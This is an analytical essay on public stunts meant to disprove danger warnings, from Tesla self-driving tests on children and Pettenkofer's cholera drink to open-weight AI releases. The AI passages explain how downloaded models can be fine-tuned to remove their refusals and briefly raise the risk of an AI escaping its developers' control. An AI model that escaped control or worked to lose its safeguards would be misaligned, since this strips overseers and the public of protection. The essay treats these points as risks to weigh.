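# Risky public demonstrations meant to disprove warnings about AI

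## How a demonstration is supposed to answer a warning

When someone warns that a technology is dangerous, a doubter sometimes responds by using it in public and pointing out that nobody was hurt. Carmine Cupani, who runs a car repair shop in North Carolina, wanted to refute a video in which a Tesla using the company's "full self-driving" software hit child-size mannequins. In August 2022 he had his 11-year-old son stand in a parking lot and drove a Tesla towards him at 35 miles an hour with the software on. The car stopped well short of the boy, as McFarland reported in *People are now testing Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ on real kids*.

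Every such case has five parts: a danger claim, a test, the people who bear the test's risk, an outcome, and a conclusion somebody draws from it. A danger claim is a warning that a technology will or may cause a stated harm to stated people under stated conditions. Here it came from Dan O'Dowd, the software executive behind the mannequin video. O'Dowd wrote in a post, reproduced in Fortune (2022), that Teslas on this software "will indiscriminately mow down children", and demanded that the US road-safety regulator ban it until Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, proved otherwise. The test was a drive across a parking lot. The boy bore nearly all of the risk, while his father, who was behind the wheel, bore almost none. A bystander is a person whom a demonstration puts at risk without that person's agreement. The boy probably counts as one, because it is doubtful that an 11-year-old can agree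 to such a thing.

The outcome deserves a separate entry because accounts of it can differ. McFarland says the car braked to a stop, while Notebookcheck's *YouTube tries to pull all FSD Beta child crash stunts* describes it swerving around the boy. More generally, an outcome is called harmless when nobody saw any harm, whether or not any occurred. The distinction matters little in a parking lot, where any harm would be easy to see, but harm from radiation, infection or the misuse of software may turn up years later or in another country.

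### Matching the test to the warning

Most of the argument is about the step from outcome to conclusion, and there it helps to be exact about what a danger claim contains. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that to state a risk is to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each way for things to go wrong gives one triplet of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole set of them:

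R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

They objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because multiplying makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. Paté-Cornell (2025) adds a time span, defining risk in its simplest form as the probability that something fails within a given period. A warning usually also specifies who will suffer. A complete danger claim therefore includes a harm, a population, a probability and a time span, and a test answers the claim only if it matches all four.

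Cupani's drive matched the harm well enough, since the question was whether the car would hit a child. It matched the population less well, because, as Notebookcheck pointed out, the boy was fairly tall for this purpose and the mannequins were much smaller. Whether it matched the probability largely depends on how one reads O'Dowd. Taken literally, "indiscriminately" means that the car hits whatever child is in front of it, and a single stop is a good counterexample to that claim. But a ban would make sense on a far weaker claim, say that the car fails to stop once in a hundred encounters. Both sides would then predict a single clean run, so it does little to settle their disagreement. The time span is missing altogether, which is partly O'Dowd's fault, because a warning with no number and no period gives an honest doubter very little to test.

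A more careful attempt took place in Britain in 1984. The Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy flasks, and because the public disliked this, it crashed a diesel train head-on into one of the flasks at 100 miles an hour in front of television cameras. Discover Magazine reports that 1,500 invited guests watched from a distance. The crash wrecked the locomotive. The flask had minor damage to its exterior and lost 0.26 pounds of its original 100 pounds of internal pressure. *Crash!* (Collins and Pinch, 2002) quotes the Board's chairman, Walter Marshall, telling the cameras straight afterwards that people who still had doubts were "not going to be convinced by anything".

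The demonstration matches the warning very well on harm, because the fear was that a flask would leak and a pressure reading checks directly for leaks. It also answers the question of probability fairly well, although the Board ran only one crash. If a container survives something close to the worst impact it could meet on a railway, nobody needs to test a thousand gentler impacts to believe that it would survive those. But this reasoning does not apply to a long fire, a flask with a badly fitted lid, or what happens to flasks and to the habits of the people handling them over decades of shipments.

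No list of scenarios is ever complete, so Kaplan and Garrick added a category, N + 1, for everything the analyst has not thought of, and asked what probability to assign it. Marshall's conclusion that the flasks were safe covers every scenario, including those in that last category. The crash tested one scenario. It gave good support to the claim that such a flask can withstand a head-on collision at 100 miles an hour, but only partial support to Marshall's broader conclusion.

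The more closely a test matches the warning, the closer it comes to running the risk itself. Hitting a mannequin harms no one. Putting a real toddler in front of a car doing 40 would test O'Dowd's claim far better, but no decent person would try it. The Generating Board avoided this problem because a pressure gauge could show the danger without anyone being hurt. Where no such substitute exists, a demonstrator has to choose between a safe test that shows little and a more convincing one that endangers somebody.

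### Reckless, wrong and brave

Critics tend to call informative demonstrations reckless, a word with a fairly exact legal meaning. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for US states to adapt, a person who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" acts recklessly if doing so is also a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.

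That definition covers only unjustifiable risks, so a person can knowingly take a very high risk without being reckless. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes an example from the Code's Reporter, the scholar in charge of drafting. A surgeon is not reckless if he performs an operation that he knows will very likely kill the patient, but reasonably thinks the patient has no other, safer chance. Whether a risk is justifiable depends on its nature and degree, the purpose of the act and the circumstances known to the person acting. The Reporter admitted that no formula turns these factors into a verdict, and that a jury ultimately has to decide whether to condemn the conduct.

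A demonstrator aims to change minds, which can be worthwhile because a false alarm may deprive people of a useful machine or a cheap medicine. But the surgeon's defense depends on having no safer option, and demonstrators usually have one, such as the mannequin Cupani could have used.

The word "consciously" is harder to apply to a doubter who sincerely believes that there is no danger. The Code has a lesser category, negligence, for someone who should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk but is not. It also makes an honest mistake of fact a defense if the mistake rules out the state of mind that the offense requires. So a sincere doubter might be negligent without being reckless.

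Kaplan and Garrick describe a case in which some people in Los Angeles put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked whether reaching in for the mail was risky, the man would have said no, and given what he knew, he would have been right. Kaplan and Garrick concluded that risk is relative to what the observer knows. Unlike that man, a doubter who stages a demonstration has been warned of the danger. The doubter may have good reasons to disbelieve the warning, but thinking it is probably wrong is not enough to avoid recklessness when the demonstration puts other people at risk. Even a one-in-ten chance of a snakebite is plausibly a substantial risk.

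Whether a test is reckless depends on the act and what the person knew at the time, not on how the test turns out or whether the person's conclusion is true. A driver who runs a red light at three in the morning to prove to a passenger that the junction is always empty at that hour may be right about the junction, but the driving is still reckless. Someone can also run a careful test that endangers nobody and draw a false conclusion from it.

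Bravery is different again, because it depends on who carries the risk. A person who knowingly takes on a danger for a good reason may be brave, even if he is mistaken. He may also be reckless if the danger can spread to others. A person who puts the danger on someone else has shown confidence, which is less admirable. The boy carried the risk in that parking lot, so if anyone there was brave, he was.

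### Models, weights and agents

Many recent disputes of this kind concern AI and depend on a few technical terms. An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as a paragraph or a piece of code. Developers train the model on many examples instead of writing out its behavior by hand. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that hold what it has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which is the finished product built around one or more models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and filters. A warning about a model does not always apply to a system, and vice versa, so here too a test may not address the danger that the warning describes.

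A developer can keep a model's weights private and let people use it only through an app or a paid connection, or it can publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Models released this way are usually called "open weights". Many people call them "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that this overstates the openness of many releases, because the training data or the full code often stays private.

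Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular use, such as drafting legal documents. It is much cheaper than training a model from scratch, and it works for bad purposes as well as good ones.

Safeguards keep a model from helping with harmful requests. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse. Others run on the developer's computers, which filter the model's inputs and outputs and monitor users for signs of misuse. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters and monitoring and can fine-tune the refusals away, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless. A clean record on the developer's servers is therefore poor evidence about how the same model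 will behave after a stranger has retrained it.

An agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as browsing, sending email or running code. The definition in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) adds that an agent can plan and carry out multi-step tasks with relatively little human intervention. This affects who bears the risk of a test. A person still has to act on a chatbot's dangerous advice, but an agent connected to the internet can do the damage itself while the test is still running.

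Developers who take a danger claim seriously sometimes withhold a model, meaning they limit or delay access to it. They may instead choose a staged release, giving access in steps and checking for harm before each one. Arguments over either choice are often about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that from existing tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases can greatly increase total risk even if the marginal risk of each is acceptable.

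### Telling demonstrations from their neighbors

A demonstration, in the strict sense, is a public act meant to show that a claim of danger is false or exaggerated. That intention distinguishes it from several other things that look much the same from outside.

An ordinary safety test is run to find something out, and a decision depends on the result. In July 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, delayed the release of an open-weight model named gpt-oss for more testing. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, recounts that the company fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, under controlled conditions, to see how much harm a hostile user could do with it. This matched the warning well, because the warning was about the model with its safeguards removed. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available,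 and released it. Özcan and colleagues object that the company judged its own work by its own framework, and that "no worse than what exists" is a standard that shifts with every new model. Those objections are fair, but this was still a test, because a bad result could have stopped the release. Marshall's train crash falls somewhere between a test and a demonstration. It had proper instruments, but the Board was presumably already confident of the result when it invited 1,500 guests.

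Doubters can reasonably object that controlled tests don't fully match real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. If so, only real use is a fully realistic test, and a doubter may propose refutation by deployment, which means putting the system into real use and citing the lack of harm as evidence against the warning. This exposes everyone the system could affect to the possible danger without their consent.

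Some demonstrations instead aim to show that a danger is real, as O'Dowd's tests with mannequins do. Such a test can usually be done without endangering anyone, and its claim is easier to prove. A car running over one mannequin shows that the failure can happen, at least under those conditions, but not how often it happens on ordinary roads.

Finally, developers release models for reasons unrelated to winning an argument about danger. Özcan and colleagues list some of the benefits of open weights: start-ups, teachers and governments get tools they would otherwise lack, and independent researchers can study the systems directly. Competition and national strategy also play a part. *Beyond the Binary*, by the same three researchers, looked at the ten most downloaded open-weight text models and found one that seemed to aim only at low cost and good performance, one from a company working explicitly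 towards artificial general intelligence, and one from a company whose mission is to open the most advanced models to all.

These releases expose people to whatever risk the models carry, regardless of the developer's motive. Özcan and colleagues write that, without substantial progress on safety, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". The word "experiment" is slightly generous, because an experiment normally tests a question and records the result. When a commentator later cites such a release as proof that a warning was empty, that argument is the commentator's, and the developer may never have made it.

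## Testing the danger on oneself

Some doubters have risked their own safety, unlike the father in the North Carolina parking lot, who risked his son's. This is more honorable and, at first sight, more convincing. The best known of these doubters is Max von Pettenkofer, a Munich chemist and physician who drank a culture of cholera bacteria in 1892, when he was 73.

Cholera had killed about 8,200 people in Hamburg that summer and autumn. Robert Koch, a bacteriologist in Berlin, had discovered a comma-shaped bacillus in cholera patients in 1883 and believed it caused the disease. If he was right, anyone who swallowed the bacillus was in danger, and the authorities ought to isolate patients, disinfect their belongings and filter the drinking water.

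Pettenkofer accepted that the bacillus had something to do with cholera, but he didn't think it could cause the disease alone. Burnett explains in *Ingestion / The X Factor* that Pettenkofer thought three things had to coincide: a germ (x), some condition of the place (y) and a susceptible person (z). He could say little about y except that the type of soil and its dampness mattered. According to the British Medical Journal's report of November 19, 1892, which Burnett reprints in part, one of his main reasons for the theory was that some places escaped cholera even when x and z were present.

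Pettenkofer had earned a hearing by persuading Munich to build sewers and pipe in clean water. Kißkalt (1944), in *Max von Pettenkofer*, reports that the city's yearly deaths fell from 41.6 to 18 per thousand inhabitants between 1871 and 1906. After the Hamburg epidemic, a proposed national law threatened to make Koch's view official policy. Brabin and Brabin (2024), in *The relevance to medical science of doctors’ self-challenge experiments with pathogens*, see Pettenkofer's drinking of cholera bacteria as an attempt to save his life's work.

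### What Pettenkofer drank, and what followed

On October 7, in front of witnesses, Pettenkofer swallowed a cubic centimeter of broth that by his own estimate held about a billion bacilli. He took bicarbonate of soda with it to neutralize his stomach acid, which might have harmed the bacteria. This precaution was fair-minded because it removed an excuse his opponents could have used. He also got the culture from his opponents. Brabin and Brabin say he requested it from Georg Gaffky, a colleague of Koch's, while Kißkalt says it came from Koch himself.

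Over the following days he had copious watery diarrhea, full of cholera bacilli. But he felt no nausea, ate well and ran no fever, and he concluded that bacilli from a pure culture could cause diarrhea but not cholera. His pupil Rudolf Emmerich repeated the test ten days later and became sicker. Brabin and Brabin class Emmerich's illness as severe cholera, but he too survived.

When Pettenkofer drank the cholera culture, it was a dramatic test but a poor one for deciding between the two theories. He thought cholera needed the right local conditions, so he expected little or no illness in a city without an epidemic. Koch thought most people who swallow the bacillus have little or no illness anywhere. Drinking the culture in a town with a cholera epidemic would have been more informative, and Pettenkofer himself apparently called for tests of that kind.

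Nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as cholera, and a pure culture had made two healthy men ill. Pettenkofer offered this outcome as evidence against Koch's theory, but a medical handbook of 1900 used it to support the theory. The handbook, quoted in Paget's *What We Owe to Experiments on Animals* (1904), cited tests in Munich and Paris as positive evidence that the bacillus causes the disease.

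### More professors

On December 31, 1892, Friedrich Löffler, a pupil of Koch's, told a medical society in Greifswald that if more professors had tried the same thing, some would presumably have become severely ill and died. The Viennese pathologist Stricker quotes this objection in *Studien zur Cholerafrage* and admits how much it mattered to him. His laboratory was giving cholera bacilli to volunteers that winter, and he wrote that if Löffler was right, this work belonged before a criminal court, because every additional volunteer made a death more likely.

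The Vienna group worked more methodically than Pettenkofer had. Paul Hasterlik, who ran the tests, began by licking a needle that he had dipped in a culture. He stayed well, but the culture was weeks old and might have lost its strength, so he took a larger dose of a fresh one from Budapest and stayed well again. Because Hasterlik might have been immune, a laboratory servant named Franz Altenburger then swallowed almost a cubic centimeter. He suffered little more than gas.

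After eight tests on six people, Stricker added to his count Pettenkofer, Emmerich and a British army doctor named Wall, who had experimented on himself during an epidemic in Budapest. "Nine experiments on humans and no death!" he wrote. That was true, but the eighth test went so badly that he ended the series. The volunteer vomited everything he swallowed, until the staff gave him only ice and drops of cognac, and his diarrhea soaked into the floor of Stricker's workroom. Stricker also noticed that sturdy people resisted the bacilli while weaker ones seemed to fall ill. This should have worried him more than it did, because an epidemic also infects weaker people.

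Koch answered in 1893 with figures from two ships in Hamburg harbor whose crews had drunk or used contaminated water. *Professor Koch on the Bacteriological Diagnosis of Cholera* reports two severe and four mild cases among 24 people on one ship, and the same numbers among 17 on the other. Roughly one person in ten fell severely ill, so it was about what Koch would have expected that two professors got nothing worse than diarrhea. Even if the self-tests had produced no symptoms, he argued, they would not have counted against the bacillus as the cause of cholera, because most people exposed in the ordinary way do not fall ill either.

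He also said that a fair test would require a considerable number of people to swallow fresh, fully virulent bacilli. Some would have to take them on an empty stomach with plenty of cold water. Others would have to wait for diarrhea to start and then eat foods known to make cholera worse. If all of them had only mild illness, he would look for some further cause. Koch thought the tests already done were useful for learning what the bacilli could do, but he said they "do not prove what those who subjected themselves to them intended to prove".

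Löffler turned out to be right. By the time Koch wrote, a self-test in Paris had already produced the severe symptoms, and Kißkalt notes that later laboratory infections with pure cultures were fatal. It is less certain why Pettenkofer was only mildly affected, but LMU's *The father of hygiene* (2018) suggests that he had probably caught cholera as a child and kept some immunity. If so, his result was an especially poor guide to the danger for the people of Hamburg.

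Comparing the water supplies of two neighboring cities gave much better evidence than the self-experiment. Hamburg piped in unfiltered water from the Elbe, while Altona took dirtier water from further downstream and filtered it through sand. Koch described a street on the boundary where the Hamburg side had cholera and the Altona side had none. One crowded group of workers' houses belonged to Hamburg but got its water from Altona, and it had no cases. Soil, weather and sewers were the same on both sides. Pettenkofer replied that unfiltered water had dirtied the soil and so made it suitable for the germ. Koch pointed out that tap water contains very little dirt compared with what any household produces in a day.

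Pettenkofer's drink also put bystanders at risk. On the ships, besides the sick sailors, Koch's staff found people who hardly seemed ill but whose feces contained cholera bacilli. Koch considered such cases the most dangerous for spreading the disease, because nobody isolates them. Pettenkofer was such a case for days, in a city of several hundred thousand people. Kißkalt says that neither Pettenkofer nor Emmerich infected anyone. Stricker took this danger more seriously. He kept his volunteers in the institute and had their waste disinfected with carbolic acid, though he let them out for walks while they felt well.

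### Surviving the wrong test

Pettenkofer's survival did not stop the new law, which passed in 1900. Some earlier self-tests had more influence. In 1816 the French physician Nicolas Chervin drank large amounts of a yellow fever patient's black vomit without ill effects. Brabin and Brabin report that his findings led to the end of French quarantine laws in 1828. Antoine Clot, another French doctor, put pus from a plague patient into a cut in his skin in 1835 and stayed well. He became a prominent opponent of the idea that plague was contagious, and in 1841 England and Australia abolished their plague quarantines.

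Chervin was not alone. Brabin and Brabin list about eight doctors who tested yellow fever on themselves before 1873, and all those whose outcomes are recorded stayed healthy. One of them, Stubbins Firth, slept beside patients, swallowed their vomit and injected their blood. Mosquitoes carry the disease, so these results were weak evidence of safety. In Cuba in 1900 and 1901, participants in experiments finally let themselves be bitten by mosquitoes that had fed on patients. Two of them, the physician Lazear and the nurse Clara Maass, died.

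Chervin was right that yellow fever does not normally pass directly from one person to another. But he could not show by drinking vomit that a ship with yellow fever aboard was safe to let into port. Repeating the experiment with more doctors would not have helped, because they would all have been testing the same wrong route of transmission.

A self-test can also mislead when the route of exposure is right but the tester differs from the people at risk. In the 1930s the American researchers John Kolmer and Maurice Brodie each injected himself with the polio vaccine he was developing, and neither was seriously harmed. Both vaccines later gave polio to some of the children who received them.

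### Thomas Midgley's hands and lungs

Pettenkofer tested a dose that could have killed him. Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer, gave a demonstration in 1924 that was weaker in almost every respect. Midgley had discovered that a little tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid, stops gasoline engines from knocking. In late October, workers making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and convulse. Five of them died and dozens more fell ill.

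On October 30 Midgley met reporters in New York. He rubbed the liquid on his hands, breathed its vapor from a bottle for about a minute, and told them he could do this every day without harm. He had reason to know better, because early in 1923 he had taken time off to recover from lead poisoning from his own work on the additive.

The deaths at the refinery supported the claim that people who make the lead compound for weeks in a closed building may be poisoned. Lead builds up in the body, so a minute's exposure is almost no evidence about that danger. Some public health scientists also warned about the exhaust of millions of cars. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that this poisoning would come on so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in use nearly everywhere before the public noticed. Midgley's test did not address this danger, because exhaust contains mostly other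 lead compounds, the people breathing it would include small children, and the exposure would last for decades. The industry later demanded that its critics prove harm, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped only in 2021.

Midgley's other famous demonstration was much better, because it tested for the dangers people feared, which were sudden poisoning and fire. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulfur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison a household if they leaked, and some of them could also burn. Midgley and his colleagues developed a replacement, sold as Freon. At a meeting of the American Chemical Society in 1930, he inhaled a lungful of it and breathed it out over a candle, which went out. He was right about both dangers, and Freon probably saved many lives in kitchens.

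Freon also damaged the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Chemists did not work out how this could happen until 1974, so Midgley had no warning about it to answer in 1930. This damage belongs in Kaplan and Garrick's extra category, for scenarios that nobody has thought of. When Midgley inhaled the gas, he gave good evidence that Freon would not poison a family in its kitchen, but no evidence about what millions of leaking refrigerators would do to the upper atmosphere.

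### When the experimenter expects to fall ill

Self-experiments can be excellent evidence. In 1984 the Australian physician Barry Marshall swallowed a culture of *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that he and the pathologist Robin Warren had found in patients with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Most doctors blamed stomach trouble on acid and stress, and a skeptic could say that the bacterium merely settled in stomachs that were already inflamed. Marshall thought the bacterium caused gastritis, in which case a healthy man who drank it would develop the condition. He had a doctor check beforehand that his stomach was healthy, and within about ten days of drinking the culture he had gastritis.

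Marshall's result was stronger evidence than Pettenkofer's because it would have been much less likely if his theory were wrong. A healthy stomach is unlikely to become inflamed by coincidence within days of drinking the bacterium, so even a single case strongly supported Marshall. Pettenkofer was likely to escape severe cholera whichever theory was true. Marshall had shown only that the bacterium could cause gastritis, and the link to ulcers needed other evidence. Arthur Morris, a doctor in New Zealand, repeated the experiment in 1987, and his infection lasted three years. Marshall shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

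He was also trying to show that something was harmful, so success meant getting ill, which can be fatal. In 1885 Daniel Carrión, a medical student in Peru, inoculated himself with blood from the skin lesion of a patient with verruga peruana. He died of Oroya fever, which doctors had thought was a separate illness, and his death helped establish that one microbe causes both.

Marshall took his drink in private and without telling his institution, so it was not a demonstration in this report's sense. He also was not trying to reassure anyone, which would have been much harder to do with a single test.

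### What an audience learns from it

These demonstrations are so persuasive partly because the person performing them takes a personal risk. A man who says that a liquid is harmless may be lying, especially if he sells it, but if he drinks it he probably believes what he says, because a liar would be risking his life. Self-exposure is therefore decent evidence of sincerity. It is evidence of safety only to the extent that the person's beliefs are well founded, and the audience usually has to judge that from other things, such as the data he has collected.

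There was little doubt about Pettenkofer's sincerity. He had defended his theory for decades, and he refused when his students offered to drink the culture in his place. He was also not certain that he would live. Brabin and Brabin quote him as saying that if the test killed him, he would die in the service of science "like a soldier in the field of honor".

Even as evidence of sincerity, Midgley's demonstration was weaker than it looked, because he had less reason to fear harm than his audience supposed. The reporters saw a man handling a substance that had just killed people, but Midgley had worked with it for years and could be fairly confident that one more minute would do him no lasting harm. At most, the demonstration showed that he believed a minute's exposure was safe, which was not what worried the refinery workers.

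### The ethics of self-experiment

Research ethics has been fairly tolerant of scientists who experiment on themselves, mainly because they consent to the risk and understand it better than almost any other volunteer could. American judges set out the Nuremberg Code in 1947 in their verdict on Nazi doctors. Article 5 of the Code forbids any experiment where there is prior reason to believe that death or disabling injury will occur, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects".

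The judges qualified this exception with "perhaps", and the rest of the Code still applies. An experiment should yield useful results that no other method could provide, and its risk should never exceed the importance of the problem. Midgley's press conference would fail the first requirement because it could not have taught anyone anything about factory work.

The word "also" is more troubling. Read literally, the exception covers experiments in which doctors share a deadly risk with other people, as though a doctor's willingness to die made somebody else's death more acceptable. Many researchers have reasoned roughly this way. Brabin and Brabin quote Walter Reed, who led the American yellow fever work in Cuba, as saying that the best justification for experiments on others was to submit to the same risk. Reed never did so himself, possibly because his superiors advised or ordered him not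 to. Charles Nicolle, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on typhus, exposed himself to infected lice and stayed well, but children became infected when he repeated the procedure on them.

Although a researcher's refusal to take a risk is a good reason not to impose it on others, willingness to take it doesn't settle whether they should, because they may be frailer and may have had less say. Stricker wrote that his first five tests were on volunteers who considered taking part a matter of honor. One of them, Altenburger, was a servant at the institute where the tests took place, and may have found it hard to decline.

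Doctors gradually stopped experimenting on themselves during the twentieth century. Brabin and Brabin count 25 self-experiments with infectious agents between 1891 and 1900, the busiest decade, and find a decline after that. They cannot tell whether doctors came to doubt the method or just became less willing to take the risk. Consenting volunteers replaced doctors as subjects in much of the work, and doctors stopped accepting conclusions from a single subject.

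### Risking one's own laptop

A doubter can fairly test some warnings about AI on himself. If a critic says that an agent will delete its users' files or waste their money, the doubter can give one full access to his own laptop and bank account for a month and publish a complete record of what happened. If the agent does neither, that is some evidence against the warning, at least for users like him who give it similar work. He is risking his own property, so other people have little reason to object.

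But an agent with an email account can send messages to strangers, and one with a web browser can act on other people's sites. Like Pettenkofer, the doubter may then expose others to the danger. Cutting the agent off from the internet would help protect bystanders, but it would also remove many of the situations the warning was about.

Doubters cannot test most of the graver warnings about AI on themselves. If a model helps criminals write malicious software or convincing frauds, the criminals will choose the victims, so a doubter could use the model safely for years without disproving the warning. Nor can a developer test on himself alone whether a very capable system could escape its developers' control, because the harm would fall on everyone. He may sincerely think the danger is small and be willing to share it, but that does not mean other people have consented to it.

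## Testing the danger on other people

In August 2022, Carmine Cupani drove at his son in a parking lot, and other Tesla owners also put children in front of cars. They were responding to a test that used a mannequin, so the value of their demonstrations depends partly on how good that test was.

### Three runs at a mannequin

The Dawn Project, a group that Dan O'Dowd founded to campaign for safer software, ran the test on June 21, 2022, at a racetrack in California. According to Vice's *‘We Plan to Run Over the Child on Saturday’*, a professional driver brought a Tesla Model 3 up to 40 miles an hour, entered a lane of cones and switched on "full self-driving" within about a hundred yards of a child-size mannequin. WhichCar reports that the driver had instructions to keep both hands off the wheel and to brake only if the car hit the mannequin. The car slowed down but hit the mannequin in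 all three runs. *Industry experts cast doubt over controversial Tesla Full Self Driving failure tests* gives the speeds as 24, 27 and 25 miles an hour, presumably at impact.

The Dawn Project paid for the test, and O'Dowd had a stake in the result. In *Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin*, Stumpf (2022) describes O'Dowd's company, Green Hills Software, as a competitor in self-driving technology. O'Dowd had also just run for the US Senate on this issue alone and won 1.1% of the primary vote. An interested party can still run a sound test, but viewers had good reason to ask for the raw footage.

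The first footage left it unclear whether the software was on. Stumpf notes that the car's screen lacked the usual icon and that the line predicting its path stayed gray. Electrek (2022), a website friendly to Tesla, concluded that the software had never been on, probably because it needs map data and the test took place on a closed course. The Dawn Project sent Electrek a sworn statement from the driver, Art Haynie, who believed that it was on. Elon Musk shared Electrek's article and called the test a "scam video". Hetzner (2022) reports in *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video* that Tesla's lawyers relied on the same claim when they demanded that O'Dowd take the video down. The Dawn Project then published footage from inside the car. Stumpf thought it appeared to show the software running, and WhichCar treated the matter as settled, so Electrek was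 probably wrong.

Owners also complained that the cones might have kept the car from steering around the mannequin, and that the driver might have been pressing the accelerator, which the first video did not show. O'Dowd responded with a second test, on a crosswalk outside a school in Santa Barbara. He used no cones, the mannequin wore a bright safety vest, and the camera showed that nobody touched the accelerator. The car hit the mannequin again, according to a later Vice article. This was a good way to answer critics because each change removed one of their explanations and nobody was in danger.

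### Children in front of the car

Omar Qazi, who runs the pro-Tesla blog Whole Mars Catalog, responded by asking his Twitter followers for somebody "with a child who can run in front of my car". He promised to take over from the software if necessary and said he would stand in front of the car first. Tad Park, another Tesla owner in California, volunteered two of his children, one of them five years old.

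Johnson's *It Turns Out That Tesla's FSD Does Not Run Into Children* lists the eight runs in their video. In the first three, the car started a short distance from a mannequin and either stopped or went around it. The next two used an adult. In the sixth, the car crept towards one of Park's children and stopped. In the seventh, a child crossed the street and the car slowed down until the way was clear. For the last run, they set the speed to 40 miles an hour and went back to a mannequin, which the car steered around.

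Park sat at the wheel during the runs with his children and said he could brake at any time. According to The Verge, he also said the car never went faster than eight miles an hour. At that speed, a driver who takes a second to react can stop on dry asphalt in about five yards, so Park could very probably have prevented an injury. Cupani drove at 35 miles an hour. Such a driver needs about 35 yards to stop at that speed, so Cupani would have had to decide that the software was failing while the car was still a long way from his son. The car braked steadily and early, so he never had to make that decision. He then repeated the test on a street with Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, and the car stopped again.

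The two fathers drove at a live child four times in total, three of them using the disputed software, and nobody was hurt. Park told McFarland that he was not comfortable trying 40 miles an hour with his children, which was sensible. He had said in the video that he would trust the software with their lives, but at the speed of O'Dowd's test he was willing to test it only on a mannequin.

After CNBC asked about the videos, YouTube took down Qazi's and at least one other. A spokesperson said the site does not allow content showing minors in dangerous activities, according to Tesla North's *YouTube Removes Tesla FSD Beta Test Video with Kids* (2022). By August 18 Qazi's video had more than 60,000 views, and a copy stayed up on Twitter. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, called such tests "highly dangerous" and told consumers never to devise their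 own or use real people, especially children.

### What the replies showed about the mannequin test

Qazi's last run is the best reply to O'Dowd. The car steered around a similar target at the same speed setting when there were no cones in the way. So the collisions at the racetrack were not inevitable, and the cones may have contributed to them. But cones can't explain the results in Santa Barbara, where there were none.

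Other owners got mixed results. Franklin Cadamuro of Toronto built a "box boy" out of Amazon cartons. His Tesla slowed as it approached, then sped up and hit the boxes, but in other runs, at higher speeds, it went around them. Cadamuro guessed that the cameras lost sight of the short boxes when they were right in front of the bumper. If he was right, Park's runs were riskier than they looked, because they also put a small figure close to a slow-moving car. Stumpf's answer to whether a self-driving Tesla will run over a child was "maybe", which he considered as bad as "yes". That slightly overstates the evidence, but it is a reasonable standard for a car.

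Using live children added very little. The best argument for it is that a car might treat a dummy differently from a person, as some Tesla fans said, which would make O'Dowd's tests misleading. But a consenting adult could have tested that. One owner, who posts videos as Dirty Tesla, stood in front of his own car along with an inflatable figure, and *Tesla Owner Tests Whether His Model Y With FSD Beta Will Hit* (Loveday, 2022) reports that he was unharmed. Judging by how camera systems work, an adult is probably easier to detect than a small child, but a child-sized mannequin can test whether the car detects someone that short. Qazi's own video used mannequins for half its runs.

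The two sides also tested different things. The Dawn Project's driver had orders not to intervene, so the group tested the software alone. Park and Cupani would presumably have braked if the software had failed, so the fact that their children were unhurt is weak evidence about the software. It is more informative that neither father had to brake, but viewers have only the videos and the fathers' word for this. Even if it is true, a handful of safe runs can rule out only a high rate of failure.

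Tesla's defenders can reasonably answer that the company released the software for use with an attentive driver. The Dawn Project's most serious claim, which Hetzner quotes, was that millions of people would die every day if the software drove unsupervised. Tesla did not permit unsupervised use in 2022, so the claim was about a product not yet on sale.

The argument was much the same in 2025, when Tesla was introducing robotaxis in Austin. The Dawn Project staged a test there in which a Tesla passed a stopped school bus and hit a child mannequin in all eight runs. The test recreated a crash in North Carolina in which a Tesla in self-driving mode had hit a real child, according to Autobody News' *Group Calls for Tesla Full Self-Driving Software Ban After Failed Safety Tests*. InsideEVs notes that the test car braked from about 20 miles an hour, but too late. Some commenters thought no human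 could have stopped in time, and at least one person replied with a video of a Tesla stopping for a real child.

### Fifteen thousand posts in a day

In June 2022, two months before the Tesla videos, the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher tested a language model on thousands of strangers without telling them. He made the model, GPT-4chan, by fine-tuning the open-weights language model GPT-J on 134.5 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. Racist and antisemitic posts are common on that board, and the model learned to write them. Kilcher called it "the most horrible model on the internet".

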